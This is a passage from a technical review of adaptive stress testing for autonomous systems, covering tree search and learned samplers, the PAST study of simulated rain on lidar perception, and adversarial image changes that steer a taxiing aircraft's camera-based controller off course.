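Q(s,a) is the average total reward that earlier runs collected from node s onward after taking seed a. N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(s,a) is the number of times the algorithm has tried seed a there, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for seeds with few trials, whose averages are still unreliable.

Suppose a node has 100 visits and c is 100. One seed has an average of −300 after 40 trials, and another has −350 after five. Their bonuses are 34 and 96, which bring their totals to −266 and −254, so the algorithm picks the second seed. If that seed's average stays at −350, the algorithm returns to the first after two more trials. The value of c has to suit the scale of the rewards, since a bonus of 96 hardly matters when the penalty for an uneventful run is 10,000.

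With the formula alone, every run would try a new seed at the root and the tree would never grow deeper, because untried seeds have an infinite bonus and there are so many of them. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new seed at a node only while the node has fewer than k N(s)^q seeds. With the values Lee and colleagues chose, k = 0.5 and q = 0.85, the root has about 320 seeds after 2,000 visits, or roughly six visits per seed. PAST uses a variant that can also limit the number of next states per action, but this matters less here because each seed leads to only one next state.

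Expansion comes when the run reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, and the algorithm adds a node for it. From there it carries out a rollout, which means that it picks seeds at random until the scene ends or the system fails. In the backup stage it takes the total reward G from each node onwards and corrects the averages along the path:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + (G − Q(s,a)) / N(s,a).

The tree does not record the individual steps of a rollout, and the best run may well end in a rollout. The program therefore stores the best run's seeds separately and returns them when the search finishes.

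MCTS has an advantage over random search because it can reuse early disturbances that make a failure more likely. If light rain in the early frames leaves the tracker with a poor estimate of a car's speed, a small further disturbance may be enough to make the tracker lose the car. MCTS can start hundreds of runs from that point, whereas a random search would have to generate the same early disturbances by chance each time.

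### Deep reinforcement learning

A second family of methods trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The network receives the state of the simulation, or the history of its own actions if the state is hidden, and outputs the next disturbance. Training makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to high total rewards.

Training the network on one situation also changes its output in similar ones, while MCTS has statistics only for the sequences it has tried. Julian and colleagues compared the two on their taxiing aircraft. The network could attack from any starting position and MCTS from only one, but the network took 24 to 36 hours to train, while MCTS took one to six hours.

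Such a network has to output the disturbance itself instead of a random seed, because it can't learn anything about one seed from another. This is practical when the disturbance is only six numbers, as in the pedestrian tests, where the numbers set the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's estimates of position and speed. For a lidar scan, the tester would need a short description of the disturbance, such as a rain rate, and would leave the individual drops to chance.

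Both methods have trouble finding a first failure. Until they find one, the only feedback during a run is log p(a), which is highest for the most ordinary disturbances. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that this can lead the search away from failures, since a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely events. A distance term helps, but a good measure of distance may be hard to construct.

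Koren and Kochenderfer removed the distance term from the reward in some crossing scenarios and found cases where an algorithm called Go-Explore produced a collision but neither MCTS nor a trained network did. Go-Explore stores the situations it has reached, picks a promising one, replays the actions that lead there and explores onwards. They then trained a network on each failure from all three methods, starting close to the collision and moving the starting point back step by step. This produced a likelier failure every time. The first failure a search returns is therefore only the likeliest found so far, and a considerably likelier one may exist.

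### Failures that teach little

A search may also find the wrong kind of failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found that AST at a simulated crossing mostly produced collisions that were not the car's fault. In one, the pedestrian walked into the side of the passing car. The search also tended to find the same kind of collision repeatedly.

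One modified reward counted a collision only if the car had broken a set of formal rules about safe distances and proper braking. In most of the collisions found with this reward, the car had driven improperly more than a quarter of the time. A second modified reward added a bonus for failures unlike those already found. The basic reward would also count a crash into the van hidden behind a lorry, so a tester who wants only perception-induced collisions must define failure to exclude such cases.

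Lee and colleagues adapted the reward to compare two systems. Their search ran both in parallel with the same seeds and gave the highest reward when one failed and the other did not. In 2,700 encounters, it found 28 near-collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor. With the roles reversed, it found 39. A developer could use this method to compare two releases of a detector in the same simulated rain and find failures where the new release had become worse.

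### What "most likely" means

Suppose a car has 200 lidar points in each of three frames, and each point independently vanishes with probability 0.1. Delecki and colleagues used this kind of disturbance model, with the same probability, to demonstrate PAST on a single vehicle. A particular pattern that removes n of the 600 points has probability 0.1ⁿ × 0.9⁶⁰⁰⁻ⁿ. Each additional missing point makes a pattern nine times less likely, so the most likely failure is the one with the fewest missing points.

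| Pattern | Points removed | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing vanishes | 0 | −63 |
| 15 points in the last frame, none before | 15 | −96 |
| 45 points in the last frame, none before | 45 | −162 |
| One particular pattern with the expected number of removals | 60 | −195 |
| Everything vanishes | 600 | −1,382 |

(The first and last rows show how large the penalty L must be. It has to exceed about 1,320, or a run in which nothing happens could outscore an unlikely failure.)

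Suppose a simulation has three lidar frames of 200 points each, and each point independently has a 10% chance of vanishing. If the detector fails when 15 particular points vanish from the last frame, the sequence in which only those points vanish is about 10⁴³ times as likely as any one pattern of 60 missing points. But there are about 10⁸³ patterns of 60, with a combined probability of about 5%. On average, 20 points vanish from each frame, and the chance that the first two frames lose none is 0.9⁴⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The most likely single failure sequence therefore has two undisturbed frames, which almost no failure in this simulated weather would have.

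The failure AST reports may not even be the most common kind. Suppose the detector can fail in the last frame in two ways. It turns the car's box around if at least 15 of the 25 points on the front of the car vanish, and it loses the car if at least 45 of all 200 points vanish. AST would report the turned box, because the likeliest way to turn the box has a log-likelihood of −96 and the likeliest way to lose the car has −162. Yet the box turns in about one run in a billion, and the detector loses the car in about 180 in a billion. More than 99% of the failures would be lost cars, because there are far more ways for 45 points to vanish from anywhere on the car than for 15 to vanish from the front.

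The turned box is still useful to an engineer because it shows that the detector relies on a few points at the front of the car. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives this kind of insight as one reason to look for the most likely failure. The other reason is that its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound, about 2 × 10⁻⁴² here, applies to each sequence separately. The total probability of failure is much higher, about 2 × 10⁻⁷, because it adds up an enormous number of sequences.

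Whether a search reaches frames that lose no points depends on its actions. A search that picks which points to remove can reach them, but one that picks random seeds almost never will, because out of 2,000 random draws for one frame, even the draw that removes the fewest points would typically remove about seven. On a car with only 20 points, however, each draw has a 12% chance of removing none, so a seeded search would find such a frame quickly.

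Ending a run early affects its score. If the detector could also fail in the first frame, a failure there that needed 34 missing points would score slightly better than one in the third frame that needed 15, because the 400 points in the second and third frames would no longer count.

### Independence from step to step

The product in the objective treats each step's disturbance as independent of earlier ones. Lee and colleagues state this assumption, as do Delecki and colleagues.

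Treating disturbances as independent from one scan to the next is reasonable for the positions of individual raindrops. Lidars scan about 10 to 20 times a second, and a 2 mm drop falls 30 cm or more between scans, which takes it out of the beam. The assumption is less reasonable for the rain rate, which changes over minutes, and for fog, spray and drops on a lens, which last for many frames.

If a downpour is present in one frame in a hundred and each frame is independent, the probability of ten such frames in a row is 10⁻²⁰. If downpours last for minutes, the probability is close to one in a hundred. A tracker can often bridge one bad frame but not ten, so a model that treats frames as independent assigns almost no probability to the failures that long rain would cause. Its score also doesn't penalize unrealistic jumps, so a search that picks a new rain rate at every step can send it from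 5 mm/h to 15 and back within a fraction of a second.

Treating points as independent has a similar effect. If one drive in a hundred passes through a shower in which each of the car's 200 points vanishes with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, the average loss rises only from 10% to 10.4%. But in the shower the detector is almost certain to miss 45 or more points in the last frame and lose the car, so the probability of failure rises from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻².

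The reward does not require disturbances to be independent across time steps. Lee and colleagues write the likelihood as p(x | s), the probability of disturbance x given the state s of the simulation. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* also lets the disturbance depend on the state. A tester could make the rain rate part of the state and give each new rate a probability that depends on the last one. This would make sudden jumps unlikely without making long showers unlikely, and the log probabilities would still add up. The hard part is obtaining realistic probabilities for the changes, which requires weather records with a time resolution of seconds.

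### From one failure to all of them

Corso and colleagues distinguish three testing tasks, which give different answers for the car with 200 points. Falsification accepts any sequence that makes the detector fail. Most-likely failure analysis gives the 15 missing points and the two untouched frames, and failure probability estimation gives 2 × 10⁻⁷. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that the last task can cover the other two, because an estimate of the whole distribution of failures includes individual examples and shows which is most likely.

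Since 2023, several methods have sampled from the distribution of failures, so that each kind of failure turns up as often as the disturbance model implies. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) treats failure prediction as a sampling problem so that the search does not get stuck at a local optimum. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) uses a sampler that follows gradients, the rates at which the outcome changes with each disturbance, and tests it on a balancing pendulum, a car at a crossing and a lunar lander. The sampler must be able to differentiate the whole simulation, including the system under test, so it cannot test a black box. A weather model that deletes lidar points also has no gradient at the moment a point disappears.

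Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* by training a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to generate whole sequences of disturbances. In each round, they simulated a batch of sequences and trained the model further on those that came closest to failure, until it produced failures regularly. They report that on five test problems the model matched the true distribution better and found more varied failures than two baselines, one of which was AST with a trained network.

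The true distribution had to be estimated by random simulation, which took two billion runs and 520 days of computing time for the lunar lander.

Perception would be harder for the diffusion method than the problems it was tested on. The method needs a measure of closeness to failure, which PAST's reward does not contain, although the tracker's position error could serve. It also used 50,000 to 100,000 simulations for each problem. Delecki's random search on recorded scenes ran about 2,000 simulations an hour, and at that speed 100,000 would take about 50 hours for every 20-second scene. The diffusion method's largest test problem, an automatic system that keeps a fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, had 1,200 disturbance values, all of them errors in measured angles and turn rates. The one car in the example has 600 lidar points in three frames, and a full lidar scan has tens of thousands.

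A later Stanford method, described in the December 2024 paper on state-dependent proposals, uses importance sampling to estimate the failure probability directly. On four test systems, its estimates were more accurate than those from random simulation and earlier methods of its kind.

These methods would correct the misleading picture in the example, where a sampler would return lost cars more than 99 times in 100. They rely on the disturbance model even more heavily than AST does. An engineer looking at a single reported failure can see that no rain leaves two frames untouched, but such a flaw in the model isn't visible in a failure probability. In the example with the shower, that probability would be too low by a factor of more than 50,000.

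## Searches on recorded lidar scenes

PAST appears to be the only published adaptive stress test of lidar perception on recorded traffic. Delecki and colleagues presented it at the robotics conference IROS in October 2022. An alliance between Ford and Stanford University funded the work, along with a gift from Mercedes-Benz's North American research arm. They replayed 123 recorded scenes through a detector, tracker and trajectory predictor, and searched for the most likely simulated rain that would make the software lose a vehicle or badly misjudge where it was going. The tested software dates from 2019 and 2020, so the failure rates are for an older generation of systems.

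### The software and the recordings

The detector, PointPillars, divides the ground around the car into a grid of small squares and summarises the lidar points in the column above each square. A neural network then scans the grid for vehicles, much as it would scan an image taken from above. The tracker, AB3DMOT, uses the Kalman filter described earlier. The predictor, CoverNet, assigns a probability to each path in a fixed set of candidates.

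The recordings come from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, from cities such as Boston and Singapore. Delecki and colleagues used only scenes from the validation set, because a detector may do unusually well on scenes it was trained on. They also used only clear-weather scenes, so the test recordings contained no real rain.

PAST's results include the number of observations of a vehicle before the software failed on it, which means little without the time between observations. Delecki and colleagues do not state that time, but it was probably half a second. The lidar scans 20 times a second, but the dataset's annotators labelled only two scans a second, according to *DetVPCC* (2025), a paper on compressing lidar data. That gives 40 labelled frames per scene, the figure in *IMM-MOT* (2025), a paper on a newer tracker. Random search took about an hour for 2,000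 runs, or 1.8 seconds a run. If each run used only the 40 labelled frames, simulating the rain and running three modules took 45 milliseconds a frame. If each run used all 400 scans, the same work took 4.5 milliseconds a scan, which is too little time for a desktop graphics card from 2017.

*DetVPCC* also describes a common practice of merging the last ten lidar scans into one denser cloud before detection. If the detector in PAST did this, fresh rain in each scan would partly average out, while rain in only the newest scan would leave the detector nine dry scans to use. The 2022 paper does not make clear which case, if either, applies.

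### Rain from a seed

Delecki and colleagues changed LISA so that it accepts a random seed and returns the log-likelihood of the rain it sampled. They then ran three versions of the search. PAST (Large) uses rain rates of 20, 30 and 40 mm/h, and PAST (Small) uses 5, 10 and 15 mm/h. PAST (Prediction) uses the lighter rates and counts only errors in the predicted paths. Each search ran for at most 2,000 MCTS iterations per scene.

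They write that PAST "selects from" the three rates but do not say whether it selects once per scene or at every step. The only action in the search is the seed, so the wording could mean that the seed also picks the rate. If it does, the rain could jump from 20 to 40 mm/h and back within a second without any penalty in the reward.

Under the extinction rule used earlier, an object at 50 m returns about 80% of its clear-air power at 20 mm/h and 70% at 40 mm/h, so the jump weakens its echo by about an eighth. A jump from 5 to 15 mm/h weakens it by about a tenth. In LISA, changes of this size delete only points already close to the detection threshold. Unrealistic jumps are therefore unlikely to explain many failures on nearby cars, though they would matter more at long range. The search could still apply its heaviest rain in the one frame where the tracker is weakest.

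Delecki and colleagues also do not state whether the log-likelihood includes the probability of the rain rate. If it covers only the sizes and positions of the drops and the range noise, the search correctly ranks drop patterns by likelihood at a given rain rate but does not account for downpours being rarer than showers.

### What counted as a failure

As before, the tracker fails if it loses a track or its position error exceeds 2 m, and the predictor fails if its end point is more than 15 m off. In the large experiment, all five of CoverNet's most probable paths had to miss by that much. In a smaller test on one car, only the most probable path was checked.

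Modest errors in speed or heading can add up to 15 m because the paths are long. The project's code repository, *PerceptionAdaptiveStressTesting* (2021) from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (sisl), mentions a horizon of six seconds. Over that time, a speed estimate that is wrong by 2.5 m/s produces a 15 m error, as does a heading error of about 10 degrees for a car travelling at 14 m/s.

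Errors within the 2 m limit vary widely in importance. If the software puts the broken-down van from the earlier example at 58 m when it is at 60 m, the braking needed rises from 1.76 to 1.82 m/s², which no passenger would notice. But if a car 1.8 m wide is in the middle of the next lane, which is 3.5 m wide, and the software puts it 2 m to one side, the car appears to be more than a metre over the line.

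PAST does not count failures that the software also makes on the undisturbed recording. It can still count errors caused by LISA's detection threshold, which can delete weak points even without rain. Delecki and colleagues do not report a control run at a rain rate of zero.

### One turning car

Before the large experiment, Delecki and colleagues tried the search on one hand-picked car, which was turning left and gradually disappearing behind another object. They left out rain and used the vanishing-point model from the earlier worked example.

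Early in the search, PAST removed points in every frame. The final sequence removed none from the car until the fourth frame shown, when it removed 15 from the front. The detector then rotated the car's bounding box by almost 180 degrees, and the predictor forecast that the car would travel in the opposite direction.

For comparison, they ran Iterative Salience Occlusion (ISO), an adversarial method that uses the detector's internal features to find the points it depends on most, then deletes them until detection fails. ISO removed 112 points over the whole sequence. The detector never found the car, so the predictor could make no prediction for it. Under the simple disturbance model, PAST's failure is about 10⁹² times more likely than ISO's.

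That ratio is less impressive than it looks, because ISO is not designed to find likely patterns. It attacks each frame separately and cannot determine that three of the attacks were unnecessary. The useful finding is that the detector relies on a few points at the front of the car. Rain is unlikely to remove only those points, since it thins a car's points more or less evenly. A lamp post or the corner of another vehicle could block the front of a car much more easily.

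### Results on 123 scenes

The failure rate in PAST is the share of scenes in which a search found at least one failure. It is not an estimate of how often the software fails in rain. Random search, the main baseline, sampled rain from the same model for the same number of runs and kept the most likely failure it found.

| Search | Rain rate (mm/h) | Failures counted | Scenes with a failure | Mean observations before failure |
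|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAST | 20–40 | tracking and prediction | 51.2% | 7.5 |
| Random | 20–40 | tracking and prediction | 25.1% | 12.2 |
| PAST | 5–15 | tracking and prediction | 31.7% | 8.6 |
| Random | 5–15 | tracking and prediction | 22.1% | 13.9 |
| PAST | 5–15 | prediction only | 29.3% | 9.5 |
| Random | 5–15 | prediction only | 21.9% | 16.5 |
| ISO | no rain | tracking and prediction | 69.1% | 5.8 |

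PAST's percentages correspond to 63, 39 and 36 of the 123 scenes. Random search's 25.1% and 22.1% amount to about 31 and 27 scenes, but neither matches a whole number of scenes, perhaps because they are averages over repeated runs.

In heavy rain the tree search has a clear advantage, finding failures in twice as many scenes as the other method. Its lead is 12 scenes in lighter rain and about nine in the prediction-only runs. If the two methods had been tested on separate sets of scenes, these last two leads would be weak evidence, at less than two standard errors each. They were tested on the same scenes, so a scene-by-scene comparison could give much stronger evidence, but Delecki and colleagues report only totals.

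Random search also had less computing time than PAST. Both methods ran 2,000 simulations per scene, which took 90 minutes for PAST and 60 for random search. In 90 minutes, random search could have run about 3,000 simulations, which would hardly have closed a gap of 32 scenes but might have narrowed the smaller gaps. ISO took 200 minutes per scene. At 90 minutes per scene, running one PAST configuration on all 123 scenes takes about eight days with a single desktop computer.

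In about three quarters of the scenes, 2,000 random samples of heavy rain caused no failure. By the usual statistical rule, the chance of failure per run in such a scene is probably below about 1 in 670. At least 32 of PAST's 63 heavy-rain failures come from these scenes, so they are rare even according to the disturbance model, and random testing would need many more runs to find them. For the remaining scenes, Delecki and colleagues had the share of random runs that failed, which directly estimates the failure probability, but they did not publish it.

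ISO found failures in the most scenes (69.1%), but it has advantages over a black-box tester. It uses the detector's internal features, deletes points where the detector is most sensitive, and is not penalized for patterns that no weather would produce. Delecki and colleagues limited it to points inside the boxes of other vehicles and to 100 iterations per step because it would otherwise have taken too long. They consider its disturbances unlikely to occur on the road. Its result is best read as a sign of how fragile the detector is under deliberate attack.

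### How large the disturbances were

According to the paper's abstract, PAST finds failures with smaller disturbances than the baselines do. The published figures only partly support this, and their units are unclear.

Delecki and colleagues measured the local disturbance, the share of points removed from the vehicle on which the software failed, and the global disturbance, the share of points moved or removed in the whole scan. Both columns are marked as percentages, but their values are inconsistent with each other.

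| Search | Local, as printed | Local, if printed as a fraction | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAST, 20–40 mm/h | 0.041% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Random, 20–40 mm/h | 0.047% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| PAST, 5–15 mm/h | 0.027% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Random, 5–15 mm/h | 0.031% | 3.1% | 3.5% |
| PAST, prediction only | 0.077% | 7.7% | 3.4% |
| Random, prediction only | 0.052% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| ISO | 8.1% | impossible (810%) | 0.11% |

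Taken literally, the values mean that heavy rain removed 0.041% of a vehicle's points. A car with 200 points would lose about 0.08 points on average, which could hardly make a tracker lose it. If the values are fractions, the rain removed about 4% of the vehicle's points, close to the 4% that it changed in the whole scan, as one would expect if rain falls evenly across the scene. The ISO entry must be a percentage, because as a fraction it would mean that 810% of the vehicle's points were removed.

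If the figures are read as printed, ISO removed 200 times as large a share of the vehicle as PAST did in heavy rain. On the more plausible reading, it removed twice as large a share. Another entry is certainly wrong or mislabelled. Delecki and colleagues give ISO's global disturbance a mean of 0.11 and a standard error of 0.20, but a standard error cannot exceed the mean when no value can be negative.

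PAST's disturbances were not measurably smaller than random search's under either reading. Its local averages are slightly lower in heavy and light rain, but the differences are well within the standard errors. In the prediction-only runs, its local averages are about 50% higher. Its global averages are slightly higher throughout. These averages are also hard to compare because each covers only the scenes where that method found a failure, so PAST's include scenes where random search found none.

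The clearer difference is in how soon the failures occur. PAST's failures came after 7.5 to 9.5 observations on average and random search's after 12 to 17, or roughly four to five seconds against six to eight if the frames are half a second apart. This also affects the claim that PAST finds likelier failures. Delecki and colleagues show a histogram of total log-likelihoods for the prediction failures, in which PAST's are higher, but this score favours short runs, so part of PAST's advantage probably comes from failing sooner rather than from gentler rain. They show no such comparison for the tracking failures.

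### Why the tracker failed first

In the runs that counted both tracking and prediction failures, the methods found only tracking failures. CoverNet can only predict the path of a vehicle that the tracker is following. Rain removes points, so the detector misses the vehicle or misplaces its box. The tracker then loses the vehicle or drifts more than 2 m from it, which ends the run before the prediction error can reach 15 m. The reward strengthens this effect because it does not favor continuing a scene once an easy failure is available.

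ISO is the extreme case. It found no prediction failures because it makes vehicles disappear, and the software predicts no path for a vehicle it has never detected.

When Delecki and colleagues counted only prediction failures, PAST found them in 36 scenes, compared with 39 for tracking failures in the same rain. The predictor was therefore fragile too, which was not apparent in the combined setting. A tester who wants to examine each module has to run a separate search for each kind of failure, and each run took eight days on Delecki and colleagues' hardware.

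### The car that seemed to cut in

The paper's most detailed example is the false cut-in mentioned earlier, from the prediction-only runs. The automated car is waiting at a traffic light among several vehicles, and the one immediately to its left pulls away straight ahead. On the clear recording, the software predicts this correctly. In the rain that PAST found, the detector's boxes for this vehicle are rotated to the right, and the predicted paths curve across the front of the waiting car.

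Delecki and colleagues suggest that such an error could cause a sudden, unnecessary stop in traffic. In this scene the automated car is already standing still, so the error would probably make it start late when the light changes or brake sharply just afterwards. The same error at 14 m/s with a lorry close behind would be much more serious, but the recording does not contain that situation. The example also shows why deleting single vehicles is too narrow a test. The detector still sees the neighbouring vehicle in every frame, so a score that counted only missed objects would not include this error.

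### What the recordings leave out

PAST is an open-loop test in which the automated car never reacts, so it could not have observed any collisions. Some of the failures it found would surely be harmless. Delecki and colleagues do not report how far away the affected vehicles were or whether they were near the car's path, and losing track of a car in a side street counts as much as losing track of the car ahead. The braking-based grading that Kaul and colleagues applied to other perception errors could separate these cases without a simulator.

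The other traffic also doesn't match the weather, because the point clouds show a downpour but the drivers were recorded on dry roads, at dry-road speeds and distances.

The large experiment simulated only rain, and a search in fog or snow might well find different failures. Delecki and colleagues also did not run the same software on real rain from the same dataset. Of the 150 scenes in the validation set, 27 were not recorded in clear weather. Testing on those scenes could have given a first indication of whether PAST's failures resemble the ones that real weather causes.

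### Since 2022

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published replication of PAST and no published test of a newer lidar detector by the same method. As a next step, Delecki and colleagues proposed running PAST on end-to-end networks that combine detection, tracking and prediction, and comparing their robustness with that of modular pipelines. No such comparison seems to have appeared.

Delecki moved on to the sampling and probability methods described earlier and tested them on other systems. In a 2023 study similar in spirit to PAST, Delecki and colleagues disturbed the observations of a simulated lunar lander, and the most likely failure needed only fairly small noise early in the descent. AST is still used elsewhere, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents it for ships.

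Newer trackers are the strongest reason to repeat the experiment, because all the failures in the combined runs arose in tracking. *IMM-MOT* lists results for several trackers that use the same detector, CenterPoint, on the nuScenes validation set. CenterPoint's own tracker mistakenly gave a vehicle a new identity 562 times, and another tracker, Poly-MOT, did so 232 times. A tracker that loses vehicles less easily might keep working in much of the rain that made AB3DMOT fail, or it might carry a wrong box forward for longer and turn tracking failures into prediction failures. A new search is needed to find out which happens. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) studies how adverse weather affects trackers that follow one object at a time.

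Most related research has used other techniques. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes lidar tests that combine fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs, with metamorphic testing, which checks that related inputs give consistent outputs. Other teams apply catalogues of realistic corruptions or switch off a camera. These techniques are easier to set up because they need no probabilities, but without probabilities the tester has to judge which failures are worth repairing. Batten and Lomuscio (2025), in *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training*, use adversarial disturbances during training to make a detector more robust to weather absent from its training data.

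*Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that physical models like LISA may oversimplify real weather, and offers a learned simulator instead. To replace LISA in PAST's search, a learned simulator would also have to return the likelihood of each scan it generates, which many such networks cannot do directly.

Anyone who wants to repeat the original experiment will have to rebuild much of it. The code repository last changed in March 2022. Its set-up notes, which sisl has hidden from the displayed page, call for Python 3.6 and refer to a different detector, PV-RCNN, and to the KITTI dataset. PAST depends on sisl's general toolbox, *adaptivestresstestingtoolbox* (2018), which has not changed since December 2022.

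## Searches that alter sensor data in a closed-loop simulator

In a closed-loop simulator, a search can make use of the vehicle's own movement, because each error can add to the last. PAST could not do this because it used recorded scenes. The clearest example of AST on camera images in closed loop is a 2020 study by Julian and colleagues, who searched for small image changes that would steer a taxiing plane off the taxiway.

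### An aircraft that steers by camera

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator with realistic graphics. It taxis at 5 m/s and steers using a camera on its right wing, which takes one image per second. The software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, divides the rest into 128 boxes and averages the 16 brightest pixels in each to produce an 8 × 16 greyscale image. It then shifts the pixel values so that their average is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the network less sensitive to changes in daylight.

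From this tiny image, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline (d, in metres) and how far its nose points away from the direction of the taxiway (θ, in degrees). The rudder command is

r = 0.015 d + 0.008 θ.

The network has only 32 hidden units, because Julian and colleagues wanted one small enough to analyse mathematically. It steers well in ordinary conditions. In 400 simulations under four kinds of cloud cover, the aircraft started up to 5 m off the centreline and up to 20 degrees off course, and after 20 seconds it was never more than about 1 m from the line. In the search, a run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 10 m from the centreline, and otherwise ended after 200 m, or about 40 images.

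### Leaving the pixels to a verifier

A search that set every pixel would have to choose 128 values at each step, or about 5,000 per run. Julian and colleagues instead set the pixels with Marabou, a program that proves statements about small neural networks. For a given image, Marabou can either find a change of at most δ per pixel that would move the rudder command by ε or more, or prove that no such change exists.

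To find the largest possible effect, they ran ten of these queries at once, with values of ε spaced evenly between one known to be possible and one known to be impossible. Each round shrank this gap to an eleventh of its size. They stopped when the gap was below 0.003 in the rudder command, which is the effect of misjudging the aircraft's position by 20 cm.

The search therefore chooses only δ, whose sign sets the direction of the push. In the simplest experiments, it chooses at each step between the worst change to the left and the worst change to the right, both at the full limit.

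This method is only partly black-box. The tester does not need access to the simulator's internals, but Marabou needs the network's weights, and a car's detector is generally too large for such proofs.

### Right first, then left

With two options per step, the search found no failure at limits of 0.020 and 0.027. At 0.028, it found a way to take the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. A change of 0.028 is about seven of the usual 256 grey levels, which would be hard to see.

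At a limit of 0.040, pushing left on every image was enough to take the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035 it was not, and the search succeeded by turning the aircraft right first and then sharply left, off the left side of the taxiway. Julian and colleagues call this a new and non-obvious failure mode. With six options per step, the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it had enough momentum to leave the taxiway. That run took 46 steps, which at 5 m/s is about 230 m of rolling on a stretch of no more than 200 m, so the aircraft must have weaved widely.

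A search on recorded images could not have found the right-then-left failure, because the turn to the right matters only by changing where the aircraft is and how fast it is turning when the push to the left begins.

### What the scores measure

Julian and colleagues score each disturbance with a normal distribution over δ, centred on zero, so that small changes count as likelier than large ones. They do not give its standard deviation, but their published scores fit a log-likelihood per step of

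−0.919 − (δ/0.01)²/2.

This is the standard normal density of δ/0.01, so the standard deviation is 0.01. At a limit of 0.040, each step scores −8.919, and 11 steps score −98.1. At 0.028, each step scores −4.839, and 26 steps score −125.8. The stronger attack, at 0.040, therefore counts as the more likely failure. Both options at each step have the full size, so the most likely failure at a given limit is the one that takes the fewest steps.

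The constant −0.919 depends on the unit in which δ is measured. The paper's formula defines the density over δ, not over δ/0.01. Using δ adds ln 100, or 4.605, to every step and reverses the order, so that the 26 mild steps score −6.1 and the 11 strong ones −47.5. In that unit, a step with a very small disturbance has a density above one and adds to the score, so a long, gentle run can beat a short one. The densities of the two runs cannot be compared because one is over 26 numbers and the other over 11, which gives them different units, like a volume and an area.

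A fairer comparison gives every run the same number of steps. If each run lasts 40 steps and the images after the failure are undisturbed, the constants are equal and only the sizes of the disturbances matter.

| Limit δ | Steps to failure | Published score | Score with the density over δ | Score over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | −6.1 | −138.7 |
| 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 | −12.5 | −137.7 |
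| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 | −51.2 | −165.4 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | −47.5 | −124.8 |

The last column uses the published scaling. The strong attack still ranks first, but its lead over the 0.028 attack falls from 28 to 14. The lead of 14 would be the same in any unit. The published ranking is therefore defensible, although half of the margin came from the number of steps.

All three scores measure the size of a change rather than how often it occurs in the world. The distribution covers only the largest change to any pixel, so it assigns no probability to the arrangement of the changes, which Marabou chooses to mislead the network. If a reflective puddle brightened one of the 128 pixels by 0.3 in one image, that single step would score about −451, far below the whole 26-step attack. Yet puddles are common at airports, while faint patterns recalculated every second to push an aircraft sideways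 occur only if somebody makes them.

If the changes were ordinary sensor noise, independent in each pixel with a standard deviation of 0.01, a pattern that shifted all 128 pixels by 0.028 would be e^502 times less likely than a clean image. Under the paper's score, it is only e^3.9 times less likely.

### Random pixels and other searches

Julian and colleagues also tried replacing Marabou with random changes. At each step they drew 5,000 random patterns within a limit of 0.035 and used the one that moved the rudder command most, which took about as long as running Marabou. The aircraft never got more than 5 m from the centreline.

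A rough calculation shows why, if the network is treated as a weighted sum in which every pixel counts equally. Marabou can change all 128 pixels in the harmful direction, for a total effect of 128δ. Random changes spread evenly between −δ and δ mostly cancel out. Their total has a standard deviation of about 6.5δ, and the best of 5,000 draws reaches about 24δ, a fifth of Marabou's effect. Random patterns at a limit of 0.035 would then push the aircraft about as hard as Marabou could at 0.007, far below the 0.028 needed for a failure.

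Julian and colleagues conclude that tools like Marabou are important when there are many inputs. The same result suggests that ordinary pixel noise of this size would almost never push this aircraft off the taxiway. The failure shows how the network behaves under the worst possible change, and the next step is to find out whether any natural disturbance has a similar effect.

They compared MCTS with deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate each option's total future reward. They varied the number of options per step at a limit of 0.035.

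| Options per step | MCTS: steps | MCTS: score | Deep Q-learning: steps | Deep Q-learning: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | −147.9 | 28 | −197.2 |
| 3 | 35 | −215.9 | not reported | not reported |
| 4 | 35 | −213.9 | 39 | −252.9 |
| 6 | 46 | −249.5 | 27 | −166.7 |

MCTS did better with two and four options, and deep Q-learning did better with six. MCTS began near the centreline and the network trained on random starting positions, so the two methods may not have started from the same position, and small differences between their results mean little.

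The MCTS column has a more serious problem. Every row's options include the full push to the left and to the right, so all four searches could have found the 21-step failure with a score of −147.9, but only the search with two options did. The other three returned failures that were less likely by factors of e⁶⁶ or more under the same measure. More options should have allowed a likelier failure, but they made the tree too wide to search properly in the time available. Part of the reason may be that Julian and colleagues estimated rollout outcomes by interpolating between precomputed runs. A tester who relies on a failure being the "most likely" would have to check for this, for example by starting the larger search from the smaller one's best failure.

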